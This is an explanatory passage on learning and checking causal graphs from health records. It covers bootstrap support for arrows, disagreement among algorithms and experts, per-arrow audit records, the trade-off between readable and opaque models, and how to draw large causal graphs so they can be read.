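Okuda and colleagues refitted the model 1,000 times to see how much the results depended on which people happened to be in the data. Each time, they drew people at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and kept each person's four years of data together. The range around each estimated effect covers the middle 95% of the 1,000 estimates.

The same procedure can give each arrow a support figure, which is the share of resampled datasets in which the algorithm finds that arrow again. Suppose the algorithm links BMI and systolic pressure in 990 of 1,000 refits, with the arrow running from BMI to pressure in 520 of them and the reverse in 470. The link has 99% support, but the arrow from BMI to pressure has only 52%. A builder who reports only the 99% hides how uncertain the direction is.

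Leaving out a few patients at a time is a weaker test than drawing with repeats, which leaves more than a third of the original people out of each new list. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms’ Causal Structure Robustness within Coronary Artery Disease Patients* removed between 1 and 50 patients from groups of 267 and 597, repeating each step 100 times. It found the graphs of genetic variants fairly stable, especially when few patients were removed.

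An arrow with high support can still be false, because an unrecorded confounder that links two variables will produce the same false arrow in almost every resampled dataset. Low support is more informative because it shows that the arrow could have been absent or reversed with slightly different patients.

#### From the full graph to a recurring pattern

The full Japanese graph has 15 variables in each of four years, which is too much to take in at once. Okuda and colleagues reduced it to the five measurements. They kept an arrow only if it pointed the same way in all three years for which the algorithm had learned directions. If a link recurred but its direction changed, they drew it without an arrowhead, which happened only between systolic and diastolic pressure.

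The small picture is meant for people without technical training and for spotting when a later refit gives a different result. It leaves out guidance, drugs and habits, so it can't show what guidance does. Its stability was tested only across years of the same programme, with the same variables missing each time. Okuda and colleagues describe the pattern as a summary and do not claim that it shows how the body works.

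#### What guidance seemed to do

The model adds up the effects along every direct and indirect path from guidance to a measurement. The first three columns of figures show the estimated effect of completing guidance in 2020. For the last column, Okuda and colleagues counted everyone the programme's rule selected, whether or not they took part.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2021, everyone selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
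| BMI | −0.13 (−0.17 to −0.09) | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.03) | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.01) | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) |
| Systolic pressure | −0.74 (−1.11 to −0.36) | −0.12 (−0.54 to 0.29) | 0.20 (−0.25 to 0.63) | 0.06 (−0.13 to 0.27) |
| Diastolic pressure | −0.19 (−0.45 to 0.08) | 0.31 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) |

The weight result is the most believable. When the researchers replaced BMI with body weight, the estimated effect of guidance was a loss of about 400 grams at the next check and about 110 grams at the third, when the uncertainty range included zero. This small, fading loss broadly matches an earlier evaluation based on the programme's eligibility threshold. For blood sugar and LDL cholesterol, the uncertainty ranges for people who completed guidance included zero in all three years.

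The blood pressure results are much weaker. The drop in systolic pressure disappears in the last column, so it may reflect the kind of person who finishes a programme. Systolic pressure also fell by only 0.04 after guidance in 2021 and 0.25 after guidance in 2022, and both ranges included zero. It is hard to believe that guidance raised diastolic pressure. The rise more likely appears because people selected for guidance differ from others in ways that the 15 variables don't capture. Okuda and colleagues offer no medical reason for the rise, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured confounding.

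#### The what-if simulator

Okuda and colleagues put the results into an Excel tool for staff who give health guidance. The user enters a person's current results, changes one of them, and reads the expected value of another measurement one or two checks later. The user can also set a target for a future check, and the tool works out how much a chosen variable would have to change now. Excel only looks up effects that the researchers calculated beforehand.

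If the 95% range for an effect includes zero, the tool shows no number and reports that there is no statistically detectable effect. This stops staff from acting on noise, but users could easily take the message to mean that there is no effect. The rule also accounts only for chance. By the figures in the table, the tool would show a number for the effect of guidance on next year's systolic pressure if the builder counted people who completed guidance, but not if the builder counted everyone selected for it. A pilot with stakeholders is under way but has no results yet on whether staff understand the messages.

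### Other algorithms, other graphs

Okuda and colleagues used one algorithm. In *Open problems in causal structure learning*, Constantinou, Kitson and colleagues (2023) ran 29 algorithms on a single UK COVID-19 dataset, which tracked 17 variables, such as infections, hospital patients, deaths and lockdowns, over 866 days. The sparsest graph linked 7 of the 136 possible pairs of variables, and the densest linked 98.

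Much of the difference came from how the researchers prepared the data. When they kept the variables numeric, the algorithms produced dense graphs, with 87 arrows from hill climbing. When they divided each variable into four levels, from very low to very high, the same algorithms produced far fewer arrows. People who build models from health records routinely divide variables this way. *From Real-World Data to Causally Interpretable Models*, which presents a learned graph of heart disease in young people with breast cancer, describes the choice of thresholds as difficult and arbitrary.

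Constantinou and colleagues also drew a graph with 37 arrows from their own knowledge and counted the changes needed to turn each learned graph into it. A graph with no arrows would have needed 37 changes. Most of the learned graphs needed more, and the worst needed about 90. They then averaged the learned graphs in seven overlapping groups, keeping arrows that appeared in at least a third of a group's graphs. All seven averaged graphs linked hospital patients to COVID-19 deaths, but none had the arrow pointing from hospital patients to deaths.

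These differences considerably changed what the models implied about interventions but barely affected predictive accuracy, so a buyer could hardly have used accuracy to choose between them. Only the researchers' own graph implied that lowering the number of patients who needed a ventilator would affect deaths. Deaths were most sensitive to the number of hospital patients, the virus variant or lockdowns, depending on the graph, and in two of the averaged graphs they were not sensitive to any variable.

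This was a hard test for the algorithms because each row was a day rather than a patient, and the methods ignored the order of the days, although lockdowns take weeks to work. None of the researchers was an epidemiologist, so their graph is only a rough standard for comparison. Patient records with rules about timing, as in Japan, may well give more consistent results. Even so, Constantinou and colleagues conclude that no study should rely on a single algorithm, and their results justify that advice.

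The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, provided another test with a known answer. Patients who took their placebo regularly survived longer than patients who didn't, and doctors had used this difference to argue that nobody can adjust properly for whether patients take their pills. Murray and Hernán (2018) reanalysed the difference in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. A placebo contains no drug, so the true effect of taking it should be about zero, and any difference that remains after adjustment is a sign of bias.

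Gururaghavendran and Murray, in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, used these data to test how a novice would fare with causal discovery. They ran four common algorithms on 39 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, varying the settings as a newcomer might. This produced 15 different lists of confounders to adjust for. Only about half of the resulting analyses were compatible with an effect of zero.

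When the analysis adjusted only for characteristics at the start of the trial, the algorithms' lists removed roughly 36% of the bias, about as much as earlier published analyses. The lists left more bias than the one the trial's own experts had chosen when the analysis also adjusted for changes during the trial. Combining the resampled graphs often produced loops, so the researchers instead adjusted for any characteristic that appeared as a possible cause in at least one of 100 resampled datasets, which amounts to accepting an arrow support of 1%. They recommend that people without detailed knowledge of these algorithms use them only with an expert's help.

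### Experts disagree too

Experts also disagree about the graph, so asking them does not by itself settle it. Each of Constantinou's co-authors drew a different graph before the group agreed on one.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, ran a pilot on Asia, a textbook network of eight variables and eight arrows that describes how smoking and a visit to Asia affect tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, X-ray results and breathlessness. They recruited 20 people as expert informants, gave them descriptions of the variables but not the graph, and asked them to score possible causal relationships between pairs. Some people gave firm answers to almost every question, while others varied widely from question to question. The group also agreed much more on some questions than on others.

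This finding is modest because the plotted scores show how strongly people answered rather than whether they were right, and 20 people judging a textbook example can't show how specialists would judge a real hospital's graph. Still, the pilot suggests that one expert's approval is a weak guarantee that a graph is correct. Lin and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows the smoking arrows well but leaves the travel arrow blank, and a general practitioner who answers everything but gets some of it wrong. They want builders to give each contributor's judgment a different weight on different arrows, which requires recording who judged what.

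Builders also have to decide what to do when an expert and the data conflict. In the Pisa study, clinicians listed links they considered impossible, and the list overrode the tests. The graphs with and without the list were very similar there. This method is simple, but it lets an expert's mistake into the graph, and the data cannot correct it. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer approach, in which experts' guesses set the order of the tests but the data still determine the result.

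*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) instead combines several algorithms with an expert's answers to a limited number of questions. It found that the method beats averaging without an expert only if the expert does better than random guessing. A specialist may do no better than that on arrows outside her field.

### A record for every arrow

Builders can't remove all these sources of error, but they can show which of them might affect a given arrow. The diabetes tool could keep a record like this one, in which every entry is invented:

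| Arrow | Data used | Arrow support | Constraint applied | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function → drug chosen | 41,200 patients, 2019–2024; last blood test before the prescription | Link 100%; direction not tested | Direction fixed, because the test came first | Kidney specialist, 12 March 2026 |
| Weight → blood pressure | Same patients; both measured at the same visit | Link 97%; this direction 55%, reverse 42% | None | Nobody yet: two family doctors disagree, so the link has no arrowhead |
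| Ability to pay → drug chosen | None: the records have no such column | None | Added by hand | Regional drug committee, 2 April 2026 |
| Alcohol → low blood sugar | 310 patients with alcohol use recorded | Link 22% | Restored by hand after the algorithm dropped it | Diabetes specialist, 12 March 2026 |

The data entry should include dates, exclusions and any cut-offs, along with the software's name, version and settings, because changing any of these can change the graph. Liu and colleagues found that 27 of the 72 studies they examined did not name the software. If the builder tried several algorithms, the record should also show how many of them found the arrow. This number is separate from arrow support, which comes from rerunning one algorithm on resampled patients.

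The entry for constraints should give both the rule and the reason for it, so that a clinician can dispute it as the nurse did with weight and exercise. The last entry should name a person or a committee, give a date, and include any objections. If users later edit arrows on screen, the same record should include their changes.

Links that the algorithm dropped need rows too, at least where a clinician would expect an arrow. Readers tend to treat a missing arrow as a finding, when it may only mean that there were too few patients. In this example, the specialist restored the arrow from heavy drinking to low blood sugar because drinking heavily can cause low blood sugar, particularly in people who take sulfonylureas. A doctor who opens the record can see that the arrow is based on the specialist's judgement and very little data.

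## Weighing accuracy against simplicity

A record for every arrow is useful only if someone reads it, and nobody will read 5,000 of them, so builders have good reason to keep a model small. The usual objection, that small models are less accurate, can mean three things: that they are worse at predicting what will happen to patients under current care, that they get more arrows wrong, or that they are worse at estimating what an action would change. A simpler model can do worse on one of these without doing worse on the others.

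In the kidney stone data, the choice of operation adds little to predictive accuracy, even though its effect is the one thing the urologist wanted to know. Suppose a model ranks the 700 patients by their chance of success, and a builder scores it with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A model that uses both stone size and the operation scores 0.644, while a model that uses only stone size scores 0.628. A builder who prunes weak predictors might well drop the operation.

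### Wrong arrows and wrong conclusions

When researchers know the right graph, or have an expert's version of it, they can score a learned graph by its structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to make the two graphs match. Constantinou and colleagues counted these changes for their COVID-19 graphs.

The structural intervention distance instead counts wrong conclusions about the effect of changing one variable on another. For each ordered pair of variables, an analyst who trusted the learned graph would estimate this effect by adjusting for the direct causes the graph shows for the variable being changed. The distance is the number of pairs for which that adjustment would give the wrong answer, even with unlimited data.

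To see the difference, add eye colour to the kidney stone graph as a fourth variable that affects nothing, and compare two faulty versions:

| Learned graph | Wrong arrows | Wrong conclusions (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the arrow from stone size to treatment | 1 | 2 |
| Has all the right arrows, plus arrows from eye colour to treatment and to success | 2 | 0 |

An analyst using the graph with the missing arrow would compare the operations without adjusting for stone size, and so favour the keyhole operation. She would also mistake the link between operation and stone size for an effect of the operation. The extra arrows only make her adjust for eye colour as well, which wastes a little data but still gives the right answer.

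Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals*, found the same disagreement in real records. Their data covered 3,856 first-time mothers, with nine risk factors, such as age, weight and smoking, and four complications, such as pre-eclampsia and preterm birth. An obstetrician drew a reference graph with 31 arrows. Their method prompts a language model for several graphs, scores each against the data, and includes the best ones in the next prompt. After five rounds, it merges the top graphs into one.

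| Method | Wrong arrows | Wrong conclusions (of 156) | Share of the obstetrician's arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 34 | 83 | 0.1 |
| FCI algorithm | 32 | 79 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated rounds | 28.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3, one graph then corrected on the data | 26.4 | 51.2 | 0.4 |

The figures for the language models are averages over five runs. The Llama graph in the bottom row has slightly fewer wrong arrows than the other three. It would still mislead an analyst on about a third of all pairs, because it lacks most of the obstetrician's arrows, and a missing arrow can hide a confounder. The GPT-5.2 graph's errors were nearly all extra arrows, which do not add to the share of misleading pairs.

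Many of those extra arrows may not be errors. When the researchers showed the obstetric expert 30 arrows that their method had added, the expert rated 26 as established and four as plausible. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an expert may approve arrows that they would not have listed themselves, and a language model has read much of the same literature as the expert.

The count of wrong conclusions does not include unnecessary arrows. If someone put the 13 pregnancy variables in the right causal order and drew an arrow from each to every later one, the graph would have 78 arrows, 47 more than the obstetrician's, and no wrong conclusions. Because a graph can have a perfect score and still be hard to read, a buyer should ask for the number of arrows as well as the number of wrong conclusions.

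### What an arrow costs

A score-based algorithm decides how many arrows to keep by charging for them. One common formula is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In the form that Komarasamy and colleagues use, it is

score = ln(probability of the records under the graph) − ½ × ln(N) × (number of quantities to estimate)

where N is the number of patients and ln is the natural logarithm. An arrow stays if it raises the first term by more than it adds to the second.

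For numeric variables with straight-line relationships, each arrow adds one quantity, so its price is ½ ln N. What it earns depends on the partial correlation r, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables move together among patients who are alike on the others. The arrow raises the first term by −½N ln(1 − r²), which for small r is about ½Nr². It therefore pays for itself when r² is greater than roughly ln(N)/N:

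- With 500 patients, ln(N) is 6.21. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0124, and the square root is about 0.11.
- With 100,000 patients, ln(N) is 11.51. Dividing by 100,000 gives 0.000115, and the square root is about 0.011.

An arrow with a partial correlation of 0.05 improves the fit by 0.6 in a small clinic's data on 500 patients and by 125 in a national database of 100,000. The penalty for adding an arrow rises only from 3.1 to 5.8, so the clinic's graph leaves that arrow out and the national database's graph keeps it.

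This is why large datasets give dense graphs. A partial correlation of 0.011 accounts for about one part in 8,000 of the variation in a variable. In health records, a shared coding habit, a billing rule or a weak unrecorded confounder can easily produce an association of that size. Such associations are probably not due to chance, but the formula can't distinguish causal ones from those produced by a billing rule. Doubling the penalty hardly helps, because it raises the threshold only from 0.011 to 0.015.

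A builder can instead drop arrows that are too weak to affect the decision, but must first check what each one does. Removing a weak cause that affects only the outcome doesn't distort the estimated treatment effect. Removing a confounder distorts it by roughly the product of the confounder's associations with treatment and outcome, so partial correlations of 0.05 with each would shift the estimate by about 0.0025. That is negligible for one confounder, but fifty such shifts in the same direction would add up to about 0.125.

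For yes-or-no variables, the penalty for adding an arrow also depends on how many arrows already point to the same variable. If a complication has three yes-or-no causes, the model needs a probability for each of their eight combinations. A fourth cause makes sixteen combinations, which adds a penalty of eight times ½ ln N, or about 33 points with 3,856 mothers. Komarasamy and colleagues warn that this can remove real causes from the graph. They instead penalized the branches of a small decision tree, which merges combinations that behave alike. The same formula can therefore make a graph learned from one hospital's records too sparse and one learned from national records too dense.

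### The dispute over simple models

There has long been a dispute over whether readable models predict worse. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model of pneumonia deaths in which having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Because the model was readable, clinicians could see the asthma term and have it removed. An opaque model trained on the same records would probably have contained the same pattern, but clinicians could not have seen it.

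Cynthia Rudin, another computer scientist, went further in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and instead use interpretable ones, which a person can read and follow. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also thought that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on data with meaningful columns, because many models tend to fit such data about equally well and one of them is likely to be readable.

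The argument against simple models is that illness is complicated. The guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends regression, rules and simple trees as the first choice in high-stakes care, but warns that they can oversimplify when a factor's effect is strongly nonlinear or depends on several other factors.

One large recent test supports Rudin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. The models used answers from 442,067 people in a US telephone survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. One was a readable model of the kind that Caruana used, which adds up one curve per factor and some terms for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.843 and the best opaque model's was 0.844, so the opaque model would rank about one more pair in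 a thousand correctly. All ten models had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440.

The choice of variables mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. With two more variables, a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, every model scored about 0.89, the figure earlier studies had reported. Both variables are largely consequences of heart trouble, so they do not help find people with undiagnosed disease. A buyer who compared a readable model without these variables to an opaque one with them would wrongly attribute the difference in scores to readability.

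Readability also helped the researchers find a fault in the model. With a cut-off chosen to identify about 85% of past heart attacks, the readable model identified 89% of men's and 75% of women's, and a leading opaque model had almost the same gap. The researchers could see that sex entered the readable model through terms combining it with age, general health and smoking. They edited those terms and shifted the baseline for each sex, which cut the gap to about one percentage point but slightly increased false alarms. Separate cut-offs for men and women closed the gap equally well in the opaque model, so the repair didn't require a readable model.

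In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) found that a simple checklist was less accurate than an opaque model. They started from a checklist that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals use to score patients' risk of falling. They kept its form, recalculated the points for each item and added some items from the records. This raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.91, but an opaque ensemble of decision trees reached 0.94. The gap was wider on a stricter measure, which drops when a model flags many patients who are not at high risk. On that measure, the revised checklist scored 0.85 and the ensemble scored 0.92.

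Part of the ensemble's lead may come from predicting what nurses do rather than who will fall. Falls are rare, and staff prevent many of them, so the researchers labelled patients by the care they received. Those who got at least six intensive measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation, in each three-day window for at least half their stay counted as high risk. Those who got at most one counted as low risk. Of the 498 stays in which a patient fell, 108 were labelled low risk. The researchers also report that the readable score held up better when they changed the labelling rule.

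A causal graph can also simplify a model by cutting its inputs. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, studied people with spinal cord injuries. For each outcome, they used a learned graph to pick the variables that make all the others redundant for prediction. These small sets matched or beat automatic selection on four of five outcomes. For one complication, the small set scored 0.776, compared with 0.752 for all 75 variables, but the two groups had only 250 patients and 266 operations, so the gap could be due to chance. Reducing the number of inputs also doesn't make an opaque model transparent. And because the variables are chosen for prediction, they can include effects of the outcome, so the set isn't a list of confounders.

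On this evidence, readable models are often almost as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are a few dozen well-defined facts, but they sometimes lose enough accuracy that a hospital would notice. Anyone can easily check which case applies by scoring both kinds of model on patients whose records were not used to train either.

### Short trees and opaque ensembles for treatment effects

That test doesn't work for treatment effects because no record shows them directly. Researchers have to make the comparison using simulated patients, whose true effects they have set, or a randomised trial. In a trial, the unadjusted difference in outcomes between the two arms within any group of patients estimates the effect for that group.

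The kidney stone table is already a decision tree with one question, the size of the stone, and a urologist can check both of its estimates using four success rates. An ensemble averages the estimates of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each grown on a different sample of the patients. It can pick up gradual differences and combinations of factors that one tree misses, but nobody can trace how it reaches an estimate.

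A common compromise is to build the ensemble and then fit a short tree to imitate it, training the tree on the ensemble's estimates instead of on patients' outcomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ensemble has estimated how many heart attacks and strokes the newer diabetes drug would prevent per 1,000 people treated:

| | Healthy kidneys | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 4 (400 patients) | 30 (100 patients) |
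| 75 or over | 12 (400 patients) | 14 (100 patients) |

The one-question tree that best imitates these figures asks about kidney disease. It estimates that the newer drug prevents 8 events per 1,000 patients with healthy kidneys and 22 per 1,000 patients with kidney disease. If a drug committee pays for the newer drug wherever it prevents at least 10 events per 1,000, using the ensemble's figures would cover 600 of the 1,000 patients and prevent about nine events. Using the tree's would cover 200 and prevent about four. The difference comes entirely from the 400 older patients with healthy kidneys. The ensemble's figure for them is 12, but the tree averages them with younger patients and gives both groups 8, which is accurate for neither.

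The tree also leaves out how the ensemble reached its estimates. The ensemble may have adjusted for ability to pay, but the tree splits only on factors that change the size of the benefit, so ability to pay never appears. A doctor who reads the tree can't tell whether the ensemble adjusted for it. She may also conclude that kidney disease makes the drug work, when the tree shows only that the benefit differs between patients with and without kidney disease.

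A tree that imitates an ensemble also copies its mistakes. Suppose the ensemble omitted ability to pay and all four figures are 5 too high. A perfect imitation would also be 5 too high, and a vendor could truthfully report that the tree agrees with the ensemble for every patient. The crude tree would do better than the ensemble, because it leaves out older patients with healthy kidneys, whose true figure would be 7, below the committee's threshold.

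An uncertainty range calculated from the tree's fit to the ensemble will also be far too narrow, because the ensemble has already smoothed away most of the scatter in patients' outcomes. To correct this, the builder should choose the tree's questions using half of the patients, then estimate the effect in each branch from the other half's outcomes, with full adjustment for confounders. The builder should also print the confounders beside the tree and report how many patients would get a different recommendation from the ensemble.

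### Models built on unnamed sources

Some models are simple in a different way. They replace thousands of recorded variables with a set of underlying sources that nobody recorded. Barbero-Mota, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial on discovering and quantifying the effect of latent causal sources*, describe such a pipeline, developed largely at Vanderbilt University. It works in four steps:

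1. Turn each patient's scattered tests, diagnosis codes, drugs and personal details into continuous curves, and take snapshots at random times.
2. Break the snapshots down into sources that vary independently of one another, much as software can separate several voices recorded by several microphones. Like the LiNGAM methods, this step needs sources that don't follow the bell-shaped curve.
3. Train a model to predict a disease from how strongly each source is present in a patient.
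4. Split each prediction into the contributions of the sources, and read these as effects.

The software produces a signature for each source, which lists how much every test, code and drug shifts when the source is stronger. Someone with medical knowledge then has to work out what the signature represents. In one application, the pipeline found 2,000 sources in the records of patients with lung disease and used them to predict which people with a suspicious spot on the lung had cancer. Of the 20 most predictive sources, six were recognised causes, ten had some support in published research, and four had no published support but seemed plausible to the researchers.

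An application to lupus shows why the naming matters. One source that helped identify the disease had a signature dominated by codes for toxic maculopathy, a rare eye condition. The patients didn't have the condition, but many people with lupus take hydroxychloroquine, which can damage the retina, and doctors enter the code to justify eye screening to insurers. An expert who read the signature literally would have named an eye disease as a source of lupus.

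Neither application predicted significantly better than an ordinary model on patients from the same population. Barbero-Mota and colleagues say that prediction was never the main aim, and that the training goal that gives the best predictions is unlikely to be the one that best recovers causes. They also acknowledge that expert knowledge can confirm causes doctors already know but can't validate new ones.

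Naming signatures takes a lot of work. At ten minutes each, 2,000 signatures would take one specialist more than 300 hours, while the top 20 would take a little over three hours. A name is also a judgement, so it should be recorded in the same way as the arrows, along with who gave it and any colleague who read the signature differently. Even a well-named source may be something a doctor cannot change, so these models are better suited to suggesting research than to advising on treatment.

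### What patients and the public prefer

The strongest evidence that people would trade explanation for accuracy comes from two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The 36 jurors, members of the public chosen to resemble the population of England, heard from expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. They then voted on which of three systems should make decisions in four settings.

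| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For the kidney decision, one group of jurors wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two settings, jurors gave more weight to people's chance to learn from a decision and to spot bias. Even for the kidney decision, 13 of the 36 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important.

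Larger surveys seem to contradict the juries. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries in 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70% preferred highly accurate AI with a comprehensible decision path, and 30% preferred more accurate AI without one. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares the juries with a survey on skin cancer diagnosis, in which patients gave explanation more weight than accuracy in their choices (27% against 21%). About 42% of those patients would not rely on a system whose reasoning neither they nor their doctor could follow. Dermatologists who took the same survey gave accuracy more weight than explanation (33% against 20%).

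The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The jurors learned how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The hospital patients chose between "high" and "higher" accuracy, with no figures, so many may have assumed that they would give up little. The jurors also had five days and expert witnesses, while the patients filled in a form, often in a waiting room. Neither group is typical of people deciding on their own treatment.

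Clinicians' answers vary with the task too. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, more than 70% of the German anaesthesiologists and internists fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace an algorithm's steps. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads heart tracings, the clinicians interviewed thought patients mainly want an accurate system and a clinician who is responsible for the outcome. One clinician had found that explanations usually made patients more anxious.

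An experiment with 3,000 US adults supports that view of patients, though it didn't test explanation. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of imaginary visits about a rash and randomly varied the AI's features. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, and FDA approval added 11.1.

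None of these studies examined treatment effects, and the juries' result doesn't easily carry over to them. The jurors could take each system's accuracy as given because the organisers set it, choosing levels that made the options clear without claiming that real systems perform that way. In the heart attack test, a readable model was practically as accurate as the best opaque one, but the jurors were never offered such an option. For a causal estimate from health records, nobody can promise a patient that the unexplained system is more accurate.

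### A rule for choosing

The sensible default is the simplest model whose loss, measured on the decision it will serve, stays within a limit that the builder fixed in advance. In practice:

1. Before fitting anything, write down the decision and the largest acceptable loss. Bin Tareaf and colleagues allowed 0.005 of AUC. For a treatment, it makes more sense to count outcomes, such as one extra heart attack or stroke per 1,000 patients.
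2. Remove variables that nobody would have at the moment of decision, then fit a readable model and an opaque one to the same patients.
3. If the readable model is within the limit, use it. If it isn't, find out which question or combination of factors it lacks, add that, and compare again.
4. If a gap remains and the model only predicts, the opaque one is defensible, provided it keeps its lead on new patients at the hospital that will use it.
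5. If the model recommends an action, use the opaque one only when a randomised trial confirms that its recommendations do better. Without a trial, its apparent lead rests on assumptions that its users can't inspect.

In the diabetes example, if the ensemble's figures are right, following the tree that uses only kidney disease would lead to about five more heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients than following the ensemble's recommendations. That exceeds a limit of one extra event per 1,000. Adding age to the tree gives four groups and removes the difference, and a family doctor can still read the whole tree at a glance.

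## Drawing a large causal graph so that it can be read

A family doctor can read a tree with four groups at a glance, but the causal graph behind it may have dozens of variables and hundreds of arrows. To check whether the analysis missed a confounder, she has to follow the arrows back from the drug and from the outcome until they meet, and she can't do that when the arrows are drawn in a tangle.

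### The obesity map

The UK government's Foresight programme commissioned a well-known causal map of obesity for a project on how the country should respond to the problem over 40 years. Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens describe the map in *Tackling Obesities*. It has 108 variables, from portion size to neighbourhood walkability, joined by 304 arrows. They drew it in workshops, relying mainly on the judgement of academic experts. The map was meant to help people understand how the causes of obesity fit together, and to help policymakers think of policies and trace their side effects.

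The map has loops, so it isn't a causal graph in the strict sense. For example, when people want convenient food, manufacturers offer more of it, people lose their cooking skills, and they want convenient food even more. The map also can't predict how far obesity would fall if one variable changed.

The full map was meant partly to show that obesity is too complicated for a single policy to address, and its tangle of 304 arrows does this well. Vandenbroeck and colleagues did not expect readers to take in every arrow at once. For closer study, they provide 34 further maps, which show the central loops around energy balance, clusters such as physiology and food production, the links between pairs of clusters, and the estimated strength of each arrow. They advise readers to start with these parts.

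At a workshop described in *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research*, some health researchers valued the full map as a way to communicate, while others thought it too abstract and simplistic. *A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes* notes that critics call such maps "spaghetti" and that some researchers have tried to cut them down to the most important variables. According to *Applying system dynamics methods for local obesity prevention*, people in Amsterdam who built a similar map understood their own place in the system better afterwards. Builders probably learn more than people who see only the finished drawing, because they add the arrows a few at a time.

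### How large is too large

Lines must cross when a graph has too many arrows per variable. A graph of n variables can be drawn without crossings only if it has at most 3n − 6 links. The densest of the COVID-19 graphs that Constantinou and colleagues learned had 17 variables and 98 links. The limit for 17 variables is 45, so any drawing with one line per link has at least 53 crossings. Biologists who draw maps of diseases have the same problem. *Community-driven roadmap for integrated disease maps* describes one remedy, drawing the same molecule in several places. This removes crossings, but readers may not notice that the copies are the same molecule.

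Longer paths are harder to follow because the reader can pick the wrong line at every step. A reader who picks the right line 90% of the time at each step will follow a two-step path correctly 81% of the time, but a six-step path only 53%.

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how large a network can get before people fail to find paths through it. They showed 22 people 42 networks of 25 to 175 points. For each one, participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted points and report how many points lay between them, or say they were unsure.

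| Links per point | Size from which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 points (200 links) |
| 4 | 75 points (300 links) |
| 6 | 50 points (300 links) |

On networks with at least 75 points and six links per point, people were right about 17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the six possible answers. Their pupils widened as the networks got harder, then narrowed on the hardest ones, probably because people had given up. The obesity map has 108 variables and 2.8 arrows per variable, so it falls in the range where most attempts failed.

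The researchers also found that the numbers of points, links and crossings in the whole drawing each explained about 70% of the differences in difficulty between networks. The length of the path was a poor predictor by itself, but together with the number of crossings it explained 83%. An older experiment had found that the length and straightness of the path mattered most, but its networks were sparse, with 42 points, and 93% of answers were right. So in a crowded drawing, straightening one path probably helps less than removing lines elsewhere.

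These limits are rough. All 22 people had a background in computer science, which probably helped them, but they could not use the mouse to highlight a point's neighbours, as they could in most software. The networks were also not causal graphs. There is little evidence on dense drawings. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on network drawings, found only seven that combined dense networks with tasks about the drawing as a whole.

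### Putting causes above effects

The usual first step is to arrange the variables in layers, so that every arrow points down the page and needs no arrowhead. *A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis* (Xie, Du and Wu, 2020) presents Causality Explorer, a program that extends this layout and was designed after interviews with five data analysts at a technology company.

The program learns a graph with a score-based algorithm and puts variables without causes in the top layer. Every other variable goes one layer below its lowest cause. The program merges variables that form a simple chain with no outside links into one symbol. It then moves variables without effects to the left of their layer and reorders the rest so that fewer links cross.

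Some links still run past one or more layers, and these cause much of the clutter. Causality Explorer hides them. It puts a small mark beside the variable for each hidden cause, and the user sees the causes by hovering over it. Applied to the kidney stone graph, these rules would give this:

```
     stone size
         |
     treatment
         |
      success  *        * = one hidden cause
```

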